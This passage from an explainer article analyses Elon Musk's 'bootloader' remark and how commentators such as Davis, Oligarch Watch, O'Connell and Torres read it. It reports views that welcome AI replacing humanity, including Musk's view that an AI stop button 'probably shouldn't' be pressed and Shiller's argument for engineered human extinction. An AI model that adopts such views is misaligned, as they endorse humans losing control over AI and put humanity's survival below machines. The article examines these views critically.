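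The backstop is harder to combine with a loss of control. Humans can serve as a reserve only if the machines leave them enough land and resources to live on, and people who are not in charge cannot insist on that. Merger is the hardest to combine with a loss of control, because Musk presented it as the way for humans to keep up with AI. If it worked, there would be less reason to expect them to lose control. His 2026 forecasts are compatible with merger only if it comes too late, reaches too few people or leaves the human part with little say.

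Musk's feelings about the likely result have also changed. In 2018 he used other primates as a warning, because humans had pushed them into small habitats, cages and zoos. In 2026 he reminded Patel that humans had made protected zones for chimpanzees, and he told Isaacson that a superintelligence would probably treat people much as people treat chimpanzees in a reserve, keeping its distance and letting them live their lives. When The Economist's interviewer recalled that he had once said humans would be pet Labradors at best, he replied, "Labradors are pretty happy creatures." The novelist Samuel Butler made a similar comparison in 1863, writing that people were creating their own successors, would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off for it.

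Musk told The Economist that he could see no way to stop AI, and that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". He reasoned that the most likely outcome was "incredible abundance for all", which is a reason only if people are still around to enjoy it. Page and Sutton value the machines themselves, as the next step for life or for the universe, so their reasons would still apply if no people were left.

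## How have supporters and critics read it?

The few written responses to the remark consist of one long sympathetic essay, several hostile articles, an interview and some short replies on X. Nobody has surveyed opinion on the remark, so these responses show some of the ways people read it but not which reading is most common. All but the replies on X came before Musk's more approving post of October 2026.

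### Ginevra Davis's defence

In "The Silicon Man", a sympathetic essay published in the American technology magazine Arena in March 2026, Ginevra Davis reads the April 2025 post as partly a surrender. By her account, Musk planned until 2012 to secure humanity's future with colonies on Mars, but then Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, pointed out that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Musk had no answer, and Davis thinks he spent the next decade looking for one and then "gave up".

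If Musk surrendered, he probably did so earlier, since he told Rogan in 2018 that his efforts to slow AI down were futile. But he then founded xAI in 2023, which suggests he still thought it mattered who built the technology.

Davis also finds "wonder" or "awe" in the post, and most of her essay develops that side of it. She argues that being a bootloader need not be bad, because people do it for each other all the time. Her example is the immigrants who landed at Ellis Island, who left their old cultures behind so that their children could have better lives in a future the parents might not understand. She also argues that building superintelligence could be the purpose of the human species.

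Davis first needs a kind of purpose that requires no designer. A finch's curved beak is for cracking hard nuts, although nobody designed it. The need to crack nuts explains why the beak exists, and finches use it to crack nuts. She thinks a species can have a purpose in the same sense, and that humanity's would be to build superintelligence, because doing so would have larger effects than anything else humans ever do.

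She also explains why humans would have to come first. Carbon compounds can form by themselves in water and evolve over billions of years into animals that think, but no natural process puts hundreds of trillions of atoms in the exact order a computer chip needs. Once somebody has built a digital mind, however, it can copy itself, test a different change on each copy and keep the changes that work, which no brain can do. Davis therefore says that digital superintelligence "cannot exist without us", and that it would have had no reason to make humans if it had somehow come first.

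This explains the order of events well, but it does not show that humans exist for the sake of the machines. Finches have curved beaks because, over many generations, the birds that cracked nuts better left more young. No human ancestor left more children by building a superintelligence. Davis writes of an evolutionary "need" for one and imagines an "evolution fairy" who wants it, but natural selection cannot favour a trait for what it will lead to millions of years later. Since evolution wants nothing, her argument shows only that superintelligence would be humanity's largest effect. That need not be humanity's purpose, just as making way for mammals was not the purpose of the dinosaurs.

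Davis does not rely on function alone, because of a thought experiment in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). If people learned that aliens had bred them for food, they would know why they exist and what they are for, yet hardly anyone would accept this as the meaning of life, even though the travellers who need the food in Nozick's example are important. A function can be unworthy even when it serves somebody greater.

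Davis therefore adds three demands that people make of a meaning of life. It must be cosmic in scale. It must matter to ordinary people, which includes comforting them and guiding how they spend their time. And it must be good. She thinks that religions have met all three demands and secular philosophies have overwhelmingly failed to, but that building superintelligence might meet them.

Scale is easy to establish, since even people who expect AI to kill everyone tend to expect it to spread through space afterwards. For personal relevance, Davis points to how companies train AI. Today's models learn from trillions of words and word fragments, including novels, textbooks, ancient texts and Reddit threads. A superintelligence built this way would contain small traces of nearly everyone who has ever posted online, and Davis sees it as humanity's descendant. Musk said something similar to Rogan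 when he called AI "our id writ large", though he described what AI inherits from us less favourably.

This is also the essay's best answer to the case of the alien food. Cattle give the people who eat them little more than calories, whereas humans would be passing on their thoughts. But a machine could learn everything people have written about kindness without being kind, just as someone can read every surviving Roman author without becoming a Roman. Davis's claim also assumes that training methods will not change too much. Companies already train models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which need not preserve anything of the people whose writing the models learned from. One of Davis's own requirements was that the idea offer guidance, but it offers little, because how people live hardly matters if every stray post counts as a contribution.

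### Would the successor be good?

Davis admits that goodness is the "most tenuous" part of her case, and she argues for it as a bet. If nothing really matters, she says, people lose nothing of value by building a superintelligence that destroys them. If some things do matter, that is a fact about the universe, and a silicon mind should be able to discover it too, perhaps better than humans can.

The bet leaves out the ordinary possibility that things matter because somebody cares about them or suffers from them. A toothache is bad for the person who has it, even if it has no cosmic significance. If so, value is real, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would destroy a great deal of it. Finding out what is good is also different from wanting it. If Bostrom is right that intelligence does not determine goals, a machine could understand morality perfectly and ignore it.

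Eliezer Yudkowsky made this bet and later withdrew it, as Davis recounts. In 1996, aged 17, he wrote that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He later became one of the best-known people warning that it would probably kill everyone. Davis attributes the change to his losing faith in any meaning at all, but his own words suggest he still thought some outcomes were better than others. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* quotes an interview in which he was asked about humanity's replacement and said, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."

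Davis is willing to lose more than Musk says he is. Musk told Leibovitz on *God Coded* that he wanted people to remain, while Davis imagines aliens arriving in 10,000 years to find only an AI, busy with something incomprehensible, and argues that human life could still have had a meaning. She also mentions that people building New York killed ants that could never understand the project they died for. This raises Nozick's problem again, because the project was not the ants' own.

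### Is it contempt for humanity?

Oligarch Watch, a newsletter critical of technology billionaires, reads the 2025 post much as Davis does and is appalled by it. Its article from about March 2026 says Musk "all but said" that the point of humanity is to bring about an AI that would replace it.

With "all but", Oligarch Watch concedes that Musk did not quite say it. The article treats the metaphor as a claim about purpose, which is a natural way to take it. But Musk wrote that it "increasingly appears" to be true, which is how people talk about a forecast as evidence comes in, even when they don't want the outcome. His post also begins "As I mentioned several years ago", referring to a 2014 post in which he expressed a fear. Oligarch Watch quotes those words but not the 2014 post.

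The newsletter also cites as evidence Musk's statement that AI bots "will be more human than human" and his agreement with a post predicting that people would eventually regard human-made content as "slop", the usual word for worthless AI output. These are predictions, but he does not seem to dread them.

Oligarch Watch links Musk's remark to longtermism, the view that the far future matters greatly in ethics. It argues that longtermists would accept mass death and suffering now for the sake of trillions of happy digital beings later, and so would resist rules that slow AI down. Musk has called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", according to ZNetwork's *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*. Oligarch Watch also reports that he gave at least $14 million to the Future of Life Institute, which it describes as a longtermist nonprofit.

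But longtermism gives at least as good a reason to slow AI down. If the far future is that valuable, losing it would be the worst possible mistake, and reaching it a few decades late would matter comparatively little. Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Oligarch Watch itself reports that the investor Peter Thiel suggested Bostrom might be the Antichrist, probably because Bostrom supports a world government and some AI safeguards. The more serious part of the charge is that a longtermist may not mind whether future beings are human. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers machines as well as people.

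The columnist Mark O'Connell had been harsher within weeks of the 2025 post, in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk sees humanity’s purpose as a facilitator of superintelligent AI* (2025). He took Musk to mean that humanity matters "only as a necessary facilitator" of AI, and saw contempt in this. He compared the idea with the work of Nick Land, an English philosopher who wrote that nothing human "makes it out of the near future", though he doubted that Musk had read Land. Musk had a more immediate source in Bostrom's book, which treats the same prospect as a disaster to avoid. The word "only" is also O'Connell's, whereas Musk hoped in 2014 that humans were not "just" a bootloader.

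O'Connell has better evidence about other people in Silicon Valley. He cites Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who described a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists called it unethical to have human babies, because parents become committed to their child when they should be committed to AI. In the same interview, which Truthdig also quotes, Lanier said he often hears people call for "a disposable temporary container for the birth of AI". That is close to the bootloader metaphor, except that it also expresses approval. But this is only Lanier's account of the people he meets, and it does not show that Musk agrees with them.

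### Émile Torres and "pro-extinctionism"

The philosopher Émile Torres, who wrote the Truthdig article, sees the remark as part of a larger belief system. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies, including longtermism and transhumanism (the project of re-engineering humans through technology). In the interview on ZNetwork, which the magazine Jacobin first published in November 2025, the journalist Doug Henwood quoted the bootloader post. He asked whether Torres was talking about the same thing, humans creating an intelligence that far surpasses them, and Torres replied, "Yes, exactly."

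Torres thinks the superintelligence could either be a super-engineer that settles space and cures ageing for people, or multiply into a population that replaces them. Torres traces both possibilities to the theory that the universe is better the more happiness it contains, whoever has it. On this theory, people matter only as containers of value, so machines that hold more of it could take their place.

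The theory favours replacing humans with machines only if the two compete for resources, because otherwise happy humans and happy machines together add up to more happiness than happy machines alone. According to Torres (2025) in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, the philosopher Derek Shiller argues that they would compete. Shiller goes further than Musk's bootloader remark, concluding that people should then "engineer our extinction" and leave the planet's resources to artificial creatures with better lives.

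Torres also supplies a good defence of Musk by separating claims about what will happen from claims about what should happen. In the April 2025 Truthdig article, Torres quotes the bootloader post when describing the first kind of belief, and takes examples of the second from Page, Sutton, Faggella and Yudkowsky. In the July article, Torres names several "pro-extinctionists", not including Musk. But in the November interview, after Henwood had named Musk in the questions, Torres called the various Silicon Valley visions of a post-human future "all pro-extinctionist".

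Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the acronym is informative. That doubt is reasonable here because Torres's account of this worldview includes both Yudkowsky, who opposes building superintelligence in the near future, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who is trying to build it. Musk's membership in such a broad group is therefore weak evidence about whether he wants humans replaced.

Torres makes a better point, that Musk is building the future he predicts. Musk defended doing so in August 2026, when he spoke to employees of Cursor, a company SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He said AI would inevitably become impossible to control, so SpaceX had to build it before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, calls this "self-serving" and asks why it would matter who came first if nobody could control the result.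 Landymore was not writing about the bootloader remark, but the objection applies to anyone who treats the handover as inevitable and also sells AI. Musk's best reply is his argument at the OpenAI trial that parents can teach good values to a child they will not be able to control later. But that would favour SpaceX only if it were likely to teach AI better values than its rivals would, and Landymore notes that Musk did not coherently argue this.

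### The replies of October 2026

Musk's October 2026 post strengthens the critics' case. In it he wrote of "a great success condition", so saying that he was only forecasting is no longer an adequate defense.

It is harder to say whether the post welcomes human extinction. Torres's July article distinguishes terminal extinction, in which Homo sapiens dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving successors. Torres thinks many people in Silicon Valley fear only final extinction, and disguise this by counting their digital successors as "humanity". Musk's condition rules out final extinction, since something has to reach the stars, but it would allow terminal extinction. That is uncomfortably close to the view Torres describes. But Musk does not count the superintelligence as "humanity", since he calls humanity "biological" to set the two apart. He also may not have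 given up on human survival just because he left it out of one sentence.

Some people who replied to Musk on X were disappointed. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety group Palisade Research, asked him not to "give up on humans". Like Davis, Ladish saw the remark as a surrender, but he also assumed that Musk had been on humanity's side until then, which O'Connell would be unlikely to accept. Danielle Fong, an energy entrepreneur, recalled higher aspirations and apparently found the goal too small. These replies are very short, and people who liked the post had less reason to argue with it.

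In his reply, Guillaume Verdon professed optimism about biology rather than simply agreeing with Musk. This is surprising because Verdon, a physicist, helped found effective accelerationism under the name Beff Jezos. The movement calls for developing AI as fast as possible, and O'Connell associates its darker versions with the belief that superintelligence will overthrow and replace humanity. But a person can want faster AI without wanting it to replace anyone, and Verdon may have been partly joking.
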